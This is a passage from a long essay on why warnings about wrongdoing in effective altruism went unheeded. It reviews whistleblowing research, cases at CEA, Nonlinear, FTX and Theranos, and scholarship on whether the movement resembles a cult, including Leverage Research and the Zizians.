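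In a more recent case at CEA, a complaint stalled even though the evidence was in writing. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, a former employee writes that in November 2024 a colleague sent HR, the chief executive and several others a document containing a description of her rape, which had happened outside work, and speculation about her mental health. At least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 employees eventually had access to it. She learned of the document only because one recipient told her privately and added, "You can't let HR know I told you".

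Nine months passed with no protective action, until she filed a complaint herself. Outside lawyers decided the document was harassment, but CEA proposed to keep her in the same office as the document's author, and she resigned. She appealed to the board, and a second outside investigator found that it was sexual harassment and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

The document's author left CEA, and the chief executive apologised publicly. He said that the document had also contained complaints about a colleague, and that staff had focused on handling these confidentially so that people would not be afraid to raise concerns. If so, protecting one person who complained made it harder for another to learn that she had grounds for a complaint. She rejected this explanation because so many people had seen the document, and she called her colleagues' inaction "cowardice".

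### Gossip and unfair accusations

Close ties also help warnings spread. TIME spoke to three people at EA organisations who had heard about the trouble at Alameda and the allegations around it, while an outside investor took months to learn of its losses. The CEA employee might never have learned of the document if a colleague had not been willing to tell her. Overlapping ties may make it easier to tell a friend but more dangerous to tell someone in authority, which would explain how Bankman-Fried's behaviour became an open secret that nobody investigated.

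Gossip can be wrong, and its subject may never get a chance to answer it. In a close-knit community, the accused can lose a job, a home and friends all at once, just as the accuser can. People may therefore hesitate to repeat an accusation out of fairness rather than cowardice or a wish to protect a leader.

Both fears were involved in the dispute over Nonlinear, a small EA organisation. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who worked on the rationalist forum LessWrong, published allegations from two former employees that Nonlinear had mistreated them. They had lived and travelled with its founders, so the people they accused had controlled their housing as well as their work. Nonlinear had asked Pace for another week to gather evidence, but he published without waiting. In December it published a long rebuttal, with messages and other documents, saying that many of the claims were false or misleading.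 An extra week might have let Pace correct mistakes before thousands of people read them, but it would also have prolonged the worry of two people who feared retaliation.

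## What research shows about whistleblowing in close-knit groups

Testimony from effective altruists can't show whether they keep quiet more often than other people do. Psychologists and economists have studied the reporting of wrongdoing among students, government employees and the staff of large companies. They found that many people kept quiet in places with no moral mission, including some who had almost nothing to fear.

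### What people expect to do and what they do

*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) describes an experiment, published in 2012, with 149 students at a Dutch university. The experimenter wanted recruits for a risky study, intended to hide the risks from them, and asked each student to write a message persuading others to join. Students could report him to an ethics committee by ticking a box on a form and putting it in a mailbox. About 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported him.

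The researchers asked another 138 students to predict what they would do. Only 4% expected to write the message. According to a summary on Storyboard That, almost 65% expected to report the experimenter. That is about seven times the share who did so.

Fear of retaliation is unlikely to explain this gap, because the students had no job to lose and would probably never see the experimenter again. But different people made the predictions and faced the experimenter, so the experiment does not show anyone acting against their own prediction.

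Bocchiaro and Zimbardo used a similar set-up with 600 students in Palermo, 100 in each of six versions. The experimenter said that people in his previous study had suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations after 24 hours of isolation, and that he had stopped some of them from leaving. He now planned to isolate people for 72 hours. In the basic version, 21% of students refused to write the message. Of people who only read a description of the experiment, 86% said they would refuse.

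In another version, two actors posing as students objected out loud and refused to write, and 76% of the real students then refused too. When the experimenter only mentioned that some other students had refused, including the previous one, 26% did, which is not reliably different from 21%. If this applies outside the laboratory, people are much more likely to challenge a leader when someone beside them objects, but hearing that somebody once objected makes little difference.

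The two versions differ in more than the objectors' presence, because students in the room with the actors would have had to obey in front of two people who disapproved. A few of those who refused said they would have written the message if the others had not objected, so conformity can lead people to act in ways that look brave as well as to stay silent. Self-interest can also produce behaviour that looks brave, as 59% refused when the experimenter also wanted them to attend a series of long meetings. The researchers recorded only whether students refused, so these results do not measure reporting.

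### How far to trust stated intentions

Researchers seldom get to watch someone discover a real fraud, so most ask people what they would do in an imaginary case. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people and found that the circumstances associated with intending to report differ from those associated with actually reporting. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, objects that scholars keep repeating, without good evidence, that intentions don't predict behaviour.

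The Dutch experiment doesn't settle this, because intentions could be a poor guide to how many people will report and still a good guide to who will. Suppose 65 of 100 employees say they would report a dishonest boss, and 9 do. If all 9 come from the 65, then 14% of those who said yes reported, and nobody else did. Such a survey could help an employer see which employees are more likely to report, but it would greatly overstate how many will.

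### Fairness against loyalty

People may keep quiet even when reporting is safe, because reporting feels like betrayal. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) argued that a potential whistleblower has to choose between the moral values of fairness, which requires treating everyone alike, and loyalty, which requires favouring one's own group. They tested in five small online studies whether people who put fairness first are more willing to report.

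In one study, 83 people imagined seeing someone commit each of seven offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. They rated how likely they were to report each one from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.3 when the offender was a stranger and 4.3 when it was a close relative. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report, but the correlation was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the differences between people.

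A correlation like this could have many causes, so Waytz and colleagues next tried to change people's priorities. They had 142 people write short essays on why it is more important to be just than to be loyal, or the reverse. Those who had argued for justice then gave an average rating of 5.0, against 4.5 for those who had argued for loyalty. The essays had the largest effect when the offender was a relative or friend, and made no detectable difference when the offender was a stranger. In a repeat with 151 people, the researchers presented the essay and the questions as two separate studies, so that participants would be less likely to guess the purpose. A smaller difference remained (4.7 against 4.3).

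The researchers also tried to measure real behaviour. They had 157 online workers write about either fairness or loyalty among such workers, then showed them a sloppy piece of typing, supposedly by the previous participant. The workers rated whether that person had broken the rules and whether the researchers should bar them from future studies. Ratings averaged 4.4 in the fairness group and 3.7 in the loyalty group. The stakes were very low, since the culprit was an anonymous stranger who could not retaliate. None of these experiments had a group that wrote about a neutral topic, so it is unclear whether the fairness essays encouraged reporting or the loyalty essays discouraged it.

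In the remaining study, 135 people recalled a time when they had reported someone or had decided not to. On a ten-point scale of influence on their decision, those who had reported rated fairness 8.0 and loyalty 4.7, while those who had kept quiet rated fairness 4.5 and loyalty 7.6. This is the weakest evidence of the five, because someone who kept quiet out of fear or laziness may prefer to remember it as loyalty.

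### What federal employees did

The same team later turned to people who had seen wrongdoing at work. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, analysed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees, 58% of those invited. In the previous year, 3,770 of them had seen illegal or wasteful activity, and all but 93 of these answered the question about whom they had told:

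| What they did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Told a supervisor, an official or an outside body able to act | 1,764 | 48% |
| Did not report it | 1,312 | 36% |
| Told only friends, family, co-workers or someone unspecified | 601 | 16% |

More than half of these federal employees told nobody who could do anything about what they saw. An open secret like the one at Alameda can therefore be explained without an unusual culture. But most of what the employees saw was waste, such as badly managed programmes, and people may respond differently to fraud.

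Dungan and colleagues compared the 1,764 people who reported with the 1,312 who did not. Concern for the wider public had the strongest positive relationship with reporting. Each extra point of concern, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, which would raise the reporting rate from the overall 57% to about 64%. Each extra point of loyalty, on a four-point scale, multiplied the odds by 0.88, which would lower the rate from 57% to about 54%. The loyalty result became statistically marginal once the researchers allowed for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost.

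Fear of reprisal went with lower willingness to report in imaginary cases, but it had no detectable relationship with what people had done. Fear may still matter, because the questions about reprisal covered promotions, bonuses, training and appraisals. The researchers counted worries about damaging relationships with co-workers, or looking disloyal, as loyalty. In a community where co-workers are also friends and housemates, much of this "loyalty" could be fear of losing them. People who said confidentiality and protection would be important in encouraging them to report were also less likely to have reported.

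A single survey also cannot show whether employees' fears and values came before their decision about reporting or after it. They answered up to a year after the event. By then, some who reported might have become more afraid because of what happened to them, and others may have adjusted their stated values to fit what they had done. To reduce this problem, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 American workers about their values before mentioning whistleblowing. Workers who valued loyalty more were again less willing to report, and those more concerned for others were more willing, but the question was hypothetical.

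These workers also ranked 14 factors by how much they thought each would influence their colleagues. They put protection from reprisal near the top, concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh. Organisations that share this view will focus on protection and may overlook employees who keep quiet because they think reporting a colleague is wrong.

Federal employees who worried more about whether they had enough proof, or whether the matter was serious enough, were less likely to have reported wrongdoing. Those who understood what the various watchdog agencies do were more likely to have reported it. An organisation can change both the doubts and the understanding without altering anyone's values, by explaining what is worth reporting and to whom.

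Of the 1,764 people who reported, all but 87 (about 5%) told someone inside their agency. 1,405 reported only to supervisors, higher officials or the agency's inspector general. The other 359 went to outsiders such as the police, Congress or the press, but 272 of them had also reported internally. People who considered their organisation fair, or who said it had taught them about reporting, were more likely to report only internally. If this pattern is typical, what happens to most warnings depends on how insiders respond, and a warning that a group ignores may never reach an outsider.

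### Protecting friends

Loyalty to a particular person may be harder to overcome than loyalty to an employer. In SPSP's *When push comes shove loyalty trumps justice*, the psychologist Walter Sowden describes ten experiments he and his colleagues ran with a total of 2,847 participants. Participants typically imagined that they had seen someone commit a crime and that a police officer was asking them about it. They were more willing to protect a friend or relative than a stranger, and the difference grew as the crime became more serious.

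Participants knew that the friend had done wrong, although Sowden's team had suspected that people see a friend's crime as less bad. Participants thought that lying was best for both themselves and the friend, and justified the lie by saying that they would punish the friend themselves. A leader who hears a serious complaint about a friend might similarly believe it and decide that a stern private talk is enough. That would leave the friend's other colleagues and creditors unaware of the problem.

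People became more willing to tell the truth when they thought about the dilemma in the third person, using their own name instead of "I". A board member could easily adopt this habit, but it isn't a reliable way to expose a fraud. As Warren noted, the participants were only predicting their behaviour, and the researchers suspected that participants might lie to the police even more readily than they predicted.

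Other researchers have used real relationships. Neuroscience News' *We Are More Forgiving When People Close to Us Misbehave* reports on experiments in which people considered wrongdoing by someone close to them or by a stranger. When the wrongdoer was close to them, participants rated that person as more moral and were less keen to punish or criticise them, but felt more shame, guilt and embarrassment. In one experiment, participants came to the laboratory with a partner or friend, or met a stranger there, and then read fake answers in which the other person appeared to have lied, plagiarised or acted selfishly.

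Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran had found the opposite in 2005, that people were more willing to report someone they were close to. Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis offer a likely explanation in *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (2022). "Close" can mean a friend or someone of similar rank, and their pooled analysis of 22 experiments with 4,316 people separated the two meanings.

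Friendship and similar bonds made people less willing to report wrongdoing (d = −0.46). The average person thinking about a close colleague was less willing than about 68% of those thinking about a distant one. People were more willing to report offenders near their own rank than superiors (d = 0.34). Friends at work often have the same rank, so the two effects can partly offset each other.

These results suggest that a boss who is also a friend would be the hardest person of all to report, and a start-up that recruits from one circle of friends is likely to have such a boss. This is an inference from separate experiments, as Batolas and colleagues left the combination of friendship and rank for future research. All 22 experiments measured intentions, which may differ from what people actually do.

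### When loyalty favours reporting

People can be loyal to a leader, to the organisation or to society, and these loyalties may conflict. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that some whistleblowers report a colleague to protect their organisation. Dungan and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by other researchers in which reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them more willing to report unethical behaviour. This result fits the normative conflict model, which describes dissent by committed members.

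Which act seems loyal also depends on where people live. Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, asked 361 Americans and 336 Japanese people whether they would tell a police officer about a crime they had seen. Americans overwhelmingly thought it was loyal to conceal the crime, especially if the offender was close to them. Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to say it was loyal to report it, whoever the offender was. On a six-point scale of willingness to protect someone close, Americans averaged 4.5 and Japanese participants 3.6. The two groups did not reliably differ in their willingness to protect a distant acquaintance.

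Baldwin and colleagues attribute this to concern for society. In a later study, they made the participants the victims, so that society had less at stake, and the difference between the two countries disappeared. They again used imaginary cases and participants from online work platforms.

Loyalty to an organisation gives people the clearest reason to report wrongdoing when the organisation is the victim, as when a treasurer embezzles from a charity. That reason is weaker if a donor cheats his customers and gives the charity some of the proceeds.

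Even then, a member who cares only about the charity should think about timing. Suppose that exposing the donor today would do 20 units of damage to the charity, while a scandal several years later would do 100, because by then the charity would have hired more people with his money and praised him more often. Keeping quiet does less expected damage only if the chance of a later scandal is below 20%. This gives loyal members a reason to report early, but it will motivate them only if they can imagine being caught, which is difficult when they believe that the leader is honest or that someone else is handling the problem.

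### Who exposes large frauds

Few surveys or experiments involve sums as large as those that went missing at FTX. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, the press and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. Weighting the cases by fines and settlements raised the press's share to 24%.

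No single group could be relied on to catch a fraud. Employees had an advantage because they came across evidence in their work, while outsiders had to look for it. Dyck and colleagues credited only whoever started a scandal. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the Enron whistleblower. They may have undercounted employees, since some could have secretly tipped off reporters. They also could not include undiscovered frauds. Most of the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the cases may have been mistakes or negligence rather than fraud.

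Dyck and colleagues closely examined 27 cases that employees had exposed. In 37% of them, the employee concealed his or her identity, leaving 17 people who used their names. Of those, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many reported moving to another industry, and often to another town to escape harassment. A lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed problems at Xerox, said Bingham would never work in corporate America again.

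The 82% figure represents 14 of 17 people who had exposed very large cases, and the researchers relied on these people's own allegations. Some had also sued for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers could not tell whether those people had lost their jobs for complaining or complained because they had lost their jobs. It would be wrong to use 82% as the risk facing someone who reports a smaller problem to a manager today. The figure is better evidence that people who publicly take on a powerful company have often suffered serious harm for it.

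Congress included protections for corporate whistleblowers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that these had any effect, though their data ended only two years later. In 2019, Dungan and colleagues cited a review that found both whistleblowing and retaliation were increasing.

Analysts who exposed frauds were an exception, because they were less likely to lose standing afterwards than others who followed the same companies. But half of them already held a coveted industry ranking, compared with about 10% of their peers. Highly ranked analysts may be safer when they speak up, or they may be the only ones people listen to. Either way, a junior employee with good evidence would be at a disadvantage.

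### Paying people to report

Money made a clear difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Such frauds are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study, compared with 14% in other industries.

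Healthcare differs from other industries in several ways, so Dyck and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. It remained after they accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies. Weak lawsuits were also less common in healthcare than elsewhere, although rewards might tempt people to make things up.

Three of the employees had already collected rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, an average of $46.7 million. If speaking up cost someone $2 million in lost career earnings, they would need about a 4% chance of receiving the average reward to break even. But the cases took between five and ten years. If the money arrives after ten years and the person discounts it by 5% a year, the necessary chance rises to about 7%. The average also leaves out everyone who sued and got nothing.

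Outside the industries where such rewards were available, whistleblowers struggled to make money from reporting. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit from what he knew by betting against its shares, but stopped when he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. A newspaper refused to pay him and the government would not hire him as a consultant. He eventually got a small consulting contract from a lawyer.

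In 2010 Congress allowed the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to pay for information too. This would have done little for Alameda's early staff, who had no proof of a crime. Rewards also don't help people who report harassment or a conflict of interest at a charity, where there may be no money to recover. But they could weaken one argument for silence among effective altruists, because someone who fears that a warning will lose good causes a donor could donate the reward.

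### How the warning about Theranos got out

Baldwin and colleagues mention Theranos as a company where someone close to the offender knew about the crime and did not report it, but people there with much less power did speak up. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. She presented this as a way to catch diseases early and save lives, and many of her staff and backers revered her.

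Tyler Shultz, a young employee, became convinced that the company was hiding how unreliable its tests were. His grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the board, which gave Tyler unusually good access to the company's leaders. In 2014 he wrote to Holmes. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, sent a contemptuous reply, and Tyler resigned. His grandfather believed Holmes. Erika Cheung, a colleague who had also found problems in the laboratory, left too.

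The warning had an effect only once it reached people who were independent of Holmes. A pathologist who wrote a blog had doubts about the technology and tipped off John Carreyrou, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. Carreyrou found former employees, including Shultz and Cheung, who could tell him what had happened inside the company. Cheung also wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories, and its inspectors found serious failings. The Journal published its first exposé in October 2015, and a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in January 2022. By then Shultz's family had spent more than $400,000 on lawyers.

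At Theranos, as at Alameda, employees took their concerns to the people in charge without result. Shultz got a hearing because his grandfather was a director, but his grandfather had his own ties to Holmes and was not persuaded. The big difference was that outside inspectors had the power to enter a Theranos laboratory and see whether its tests worked. A wrong test result can also harm a patient whether or not anyone trusts the founder. Alameda's former staff had no equally obvious place to report their concerns in 2018. Theranos was also a single company with one board and one set of laboratories, so it was clear whose conduct needed checking.

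### A movement with no common employer

The usual academic definition of whistleblowing, which Batolas and colleagues quote, concerns practices "under the control of" the whistleblower's employer. That covers an Alameda trader who reported Alameda, but not a researcher on a Future Fund grant who had heard something about the fund's donor, or a charity worker with doubts about a philosopher on another charity's board. Nearly all the federal employees had a supervisor and an inspector general, while the researcher would first have had to work out who, if anyone, was responsible for handling a report.

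This kind of confusion probably reduces reporting, since federal employees who understood the watchdog agencies were more likely to come forward. But a loose movement may have some advantages over an employer, because no single manager can dismiss everyone who complains, and someone who works for one organisation can criticise another without breaking a contract. The research does not show whether these advantages outweigh the lack of an obvious person to tell.

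The findings about friendship should transfer more easily, because they don't depend on having an employer. But people in the United States, where most of this research took place, normally prefer to protect their friends. To show that effective altruists are unusually reluctant to report one another, someone would have to compare them with similar people in other close-knit professions.

None of the studies described here sampled a mission community. The closest is probably one of the 22 experiments that Batolas and colleagues pooled, in which US Air Force Academy cadets answered questions about reporting fellow cadets. Cadets live and train together and share a purpose, but they also have a chain of command and written rules, and the experiment used imaginary scenarios.

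Researchers have also mainly studied whether witnesses speak up, but most of the documented warnings about Bankman-Fried failed after someone had spoken. The studies of friends only hint that people who hear an accusation may, like witnesses, protect a friend. Researchers could test this by giving experienced board members the same complaint about bad accounts, varying whether the accused is a friend, a stranger or a major donor, and recording whether the board members ask anyone to examine the books.

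## Whether effective altruism resembles a cult

People who study cults, unlike most researchers on whistleblowing, have looked closely at groups with a grand mission and a leader whom members hesitate to question. Critics often call effective altruism a cult. The New York Post called it a "wacky cult", according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA. The claim is too vague to test, because people use "cult" both for groups that imprison their members and for groups with odd beliefs. Particular features are easier to test, such as whether members can leave, who controls what they hear, and how much of their time and money the group takes.

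### Why sociologists avoid the word

Many sociologists of religion prefer the term "new religious movement" to "cult". Eileen Barker (2014), in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, explains that in everyday speech "cult" already implies that a group brainwashes and exploits people. Finding out whether a group does these things requires a definition that doesn't assume it does. Someone who calls effective altruism a cult and infers from this that it must control its members has assumed what they need to show.

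People also form opinions of supposed cults they know nothing about. In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana. Two months later, a pollster asked residents of Washington, DC about several religious movements, one of which did not exist. One in ten claimed to have heard of the invented group and more than a quarter had an unfavourable opinion of it, according to Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*.

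LSE's *The C Word* (2024) partly defends using the word "cult". It argues that former members who use the word are describing their own experience, so scholars should try to understand what they mean. But former members disagree, partly because of how they left. In the 1970s some parents hired "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their faith. Barker's 1986 review found that people who had gone through this condemned their old groups considerably more than people who had left on their own.

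### Barker's study of the Unification Church

Barker tested the charge of brainwashing by studying the Unification Church, whose followers, popularly called Moonies, regarded its Korean founder as the Messiah. Her *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011) describes how she obtained a list of the British members, chose some at random and usually interviewed them for eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979, where the brainwashing was supposed to happen.

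Ninety per cent of the potential converts Barker studied did not join the church, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book, reported that 4% of the whole group were full-time members two years later. An American psychologist found much the same among 104 potential converts. Barker concluded that the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible.

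Believers in mind control can reply that a drug may be dangerous even if most people who try it never become addicted. Four per cent is also a lot when joining means giving up a career. Barker's figures are strong evidence against a technique that overpowers anyone exposed to it, but they are little help in judging how much pressure the remaining 40 felt once inside. Similarly, the fact that most people who hear about effective altruism never join does not show how free its committed members are.

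### Lifton's eight themes and Lalich's four dimensions

Loaded language is one of eight themes that Lifton proposed in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* for judging how closely any group resembles Chinese re-education:

| Theme | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members hear, read and say |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders secretly arrange experiences that seem spontaneous, in the name of a higher purpose |
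| Demand for purity | Everything is either good or evil, and members feel constant guilt for falling short |
| Cult of confession | Members must reveal private thoughts and faults, even invented ones |
| Sacred science | The doctrine is both holy and supposedly scientific, so nobody may question it |
| Loaded language | Stock phrases put an end to thought |
| Doctrine over person | Members distrust their own experience when it contradicts the doctrine |
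| Dispensing of existence | Only believers have a full right to exist |

The sociologist Janja Lalich built a shorter model from two groups. One was Heaven's Gate, whose members expected a spaceship to take them to a "Next Level" and killed themselves in California in March 1997, leaving 39 dead. Lalich (2004), in *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool*, defines four dimensions:

- **Charismatic authority** is an emotional bond that makes followers accept the leader's actions as legitimate.
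- **A transcendent belief system** explains past, present and future, and includes a recipe for the personal change that salvation requires.
- **Systems of control** are the visible rules. Heaven's Gate had rules for the diameter of a pancake, and members had to report to a central post every twelve minutes.
- **Systems of influence** are the peer pressure and examples from which members learn how to think and behave.

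When these reinforce one another, they form what Lalich calls a self-sealing system, in which members meet no evidence that could change their minds. They still make choices, but they can no longer imagine life outside the group, a condition she calls "bounded choice". This explains how intelligent people can make a ruinous decision without anyone forcing them, but it applies less well to the many members who left. At least half of Heaven's Gate's early followers had left by the time strict rules took hold in 1976.

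Neither list came from comparing cults with ordinary intense groups such as army units or start-ups, so it is hard to tell which features are distinctive of cults. Suppose people live together and work at all hours in 90% of cults and 60% of intense start-ups. Finding this in a group would then raise the odds that it is a cult rather than a start-up by only half. Lifton himself warned that "facile comparisons can be misleading" and that many fairly moderate groups show some of the signs.

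### Three groups within effective altruism

Barker advises distinguishing a movement from its leaders and its ordinary members, because people often attribute the traits of one to another. Effective altruism contains at least three groups that should be considered separately. The largest is everyone who accepts its ideas. Within it is a professional network that runs, funds and advises the main organisations. The third is the small circle that ran FTX and Alameda with Bankman-Fried in the Bahamas.

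Only the third group, the one around Bankman-Fried, had a single leader. Members of the wider movement don't elect leaders or take orders from anyone. In the professional network, several people had a great deal of influence, but a researcher who had fallen out with MacAskill could still apply to Open Philanthropy. Bankman-Fried controlled his companies and had no functioning board to oversee him. Many founders have that much power, though. Charismatic authority, as Lalich defines it, also requires followers to treat what the leader does as right.

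Ellison's testimony is the best evidence that Bankman-Fried had some of this authority. She told the court that he thought utilitarians could not justify rules against lying and stealing, and that working with him had made her more willing to do both. But her relief when the lying ended suggests she had never stopped thinking it was wrong. As a cooperating witness, she also had a reason to blame his influence.

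The movement's beliefs are grander than those of most charities. Some members think that human survival may depend on their work, and the movement recommends a way to choose a career. Expected-value reasoning about long shots can also be hard to disprove. Bankman-Fried gave FTX a 20% chance of success, so if it had failed without fraud, he could have called it a good bet with an unlucky result. Someone could check estimates like this against the outcomes of many bets, but couldn't judge one from a single outcome. "EA judo", which treats a critic's objection as a contribution to the project, can also make the movement's beliefs hard to challenge.

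On the other hand, effective altruists openly disagree about where their reasoning leads. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that many members, even those working on AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. The largest prize in the 2022 criticism contest went to work on GiveWell's spreadsheets. A group with a sacred science would not pay people to look for mistakes in it. Effective altruism also has no programme for remaking members' personalities, whereas this was the main daily activity at Heaven's Gate.

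Effective altruism's demands for money are modest. Giving What We Can, a charity platform linked to the movement, asks people to pledge 10% of their income. Most of the charities it recommends work on causes such as malaria, so the money doesn't support a leader. In Heaven's Gate, by contrast, followers pooled their money and their two leaders lived on it. In effective altruism's professional network, rich donors fund members. This gives donors and their advisers power over people's jobs, but it is the kind of power an employer or patron has.

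Demands on time vary much more. Someone who donates once a year gives up almost no time, while someone earning to give may have chosen a career for the cause. Two early Alameda employees reportedly needed medical attention for overwork, and in the Bahamas, members of Bankman-Fried's circle also talked business where they lived. Young trading firms and start-ups often expect the same, so this is weak evidence of a cult.

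Lifton's milieu control means keeping outside facts from members, and nobody controls what effective altruists read. The professional network keeps some secrets, such as its private Slack channel and the warnings that people shared in confidence. The FTX circle kept a much bigger secret, but it was hiding facts from outsiders, as any fraud requires. Its members traded cryptocurrency all day and gave interviews to journalists, so they were not cut off from the world.

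Effective altruists publish harsh critiques on the movement's own forum, sometimes for prize money, but many do so anonymously because they fear losing grants. Lifton described much stricter control, in which members must confess even private doubts as moral failings. No published account describes a confession requirement at FTX or in effective altruism's main organisations.

People can leave the wider movement simply by losing interest. In *Getting Good*, Harry Levov (2026) recalls hearing a talk by Zachary Robinson, now the head of CEA. Objections drowned out the last part of the talk, and Levov and some friends ridiculed the movement on a walk in the garden. The argument began to bother him anyway, and in October 2025 he went to the movement's New York conference. One lecture exerts much less pressure than a residential workshop.

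People who leave a job in the professional network can lose a career, friends and a home. But they can usually imagine another life, and many have degrees that other employers want. Bankman-Fried's circle is harder to judge. Half of Alameda's staff quit in 2018, so leaving was possible then. By 2022 his closest colleagues had committed crimes with him, and fear of prison could have kept them there even without any special belief in the mission.

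### Leverage Research and the Zizians

The rationalist community, which formed around a series of essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on how to think better, shares many members and ideas with effective altruism. It has produced about half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. These ties probably made the interviewees more open, but they also make the essay less independent.

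Leverage Research was an independent research organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers drew diagrams of one another's minds and held "debugging" sessions that could last six hours or more. In a technique called belief reporting, a person resolved to tell the truth and then announced what they "really" believed. Someone briefly irritated with their partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. This is close to what Lifton called "doctrine over person", and the long sessions resemble his "cult of confession".

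Some researchers came to believe that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Eventually people had to work around somebody's belief in magic even to decide whose turn it was to collect the groceries. The organisation split into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

Leverage's researchers lived together, mostly dated one another, and relied on the organisation for meals, transport, mail and help in a mental health crisis. Some felt helpless after they left. Each research group kept its work secret from the others, so the healthier groups could not see what was going wrong elsewhere. Experiences varied widely, and groups with a practical task, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to stay fairly normal.

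The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists, are a much more extreme case. Brennan connects them with six violent deaths and blames an obscure version of decision theory, under which a person should always escalate when threatened. Brennan admits this is partly speculation, because the group has no former members to interview.

Brennan argues that people who come to the rationalists hoping for an authority who will perfect their thinking are vulnerable to anyone who claims to be one. Brennan also blames grand stakes, which make small disputes feel enormous; isolation, which removes people who might object; and long conversations about the members' own psychology, which have no external measure of success. Brennan contrasts these groups with the Center for Applied Rationality, which tests its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and drops the techniques that don't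 seem to help.

A leader can isolate a doubter without confining them, by choosing which followers they hear from. At Black Lotus, a camp for the Burning Man festival, when a member objected to the leader's behaviour, the leader would consult several followers and soon send the one who agreed with him to talk to the member. If each of four followers has a one-in-four chance of taking the leader's side, there is a 68% chance that at least one will. The doubter then hears a sincere defence from a friend and never learns that the other three had doubts too.

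FTX does not fit Brennan's pattern very well. It had more than a million customers and an obvious external measure, profit, which should have kept its leaders in touch with reality. But an external measure protects a group only if somebody independent checks it. At FTX, most people saw false figures, and the few who knew the real ones were taking part in the fraud.

Brennan also thinks that deference among effective altruists leads only to poorly thought-out views on charity, not to violent crime. Brennan is right about violence, but people who defer to one another about charities may also defer to one another about whom to trust.

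One interviewee suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people and that their failures are more interesting to read about. That could be right. Nobody has counted the bad workplaces and shared houses in a community of similar size and age, so it is hard to tell whether half a dozen bad groups is a lot.

### Torres's case and the replies

The philosopher Émile Torres is probably the best-known advocate of the view that effective altruism is a cult. In 2019 a colleague at an institute that studies existential risk told Torres that effective altruism was "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at first, but largely agreed within months. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls the movement "a dangerous cult" and compares its leaders to televangelists, who preach modesty and live in luxury.

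Torres's main examples are leaders' repetition of the story of Bankman-Fried's frugality and the leaders' own spending. MacAskill said on television that he gave away half his income. The book he was promoting had a publicity budget of up to $10 million, a figure Torres got from a whistleblower at a PR firm. EV bought a large historic house near Oxford for about $18.5 million, and Torres says most effective altruists learned of it only from one of Torres's tweets. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* adds group houses and polyamory, and says it is hard to hear all this and "not think: cult".

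If these facts are right, they are good evidence of hypocrisy and secrecy among leaders, but neither Lifton nor Lalich treats luxury as a sign of a cult. Group houses and unusual relationships would matter if a leader dictated them or used them to cut members off. Leverage's arrangements did cut members off to some extent, though by accident. The house near Oxford is better evidence, because it suggests a few people could make a large and embarrassing purchase without telling the community. But members questioned the purchase publicly on the movement's own forum, which would be very unusual in a totalist group.

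Representatives of the movement have mostly replied that it is too varied to be a cult. Robinson told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He said it was wrong to equate the movement with AI safety, because global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, although this meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Shanil Wijesinghe, who attended the 2026 New York conference, called effective altruism "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement".

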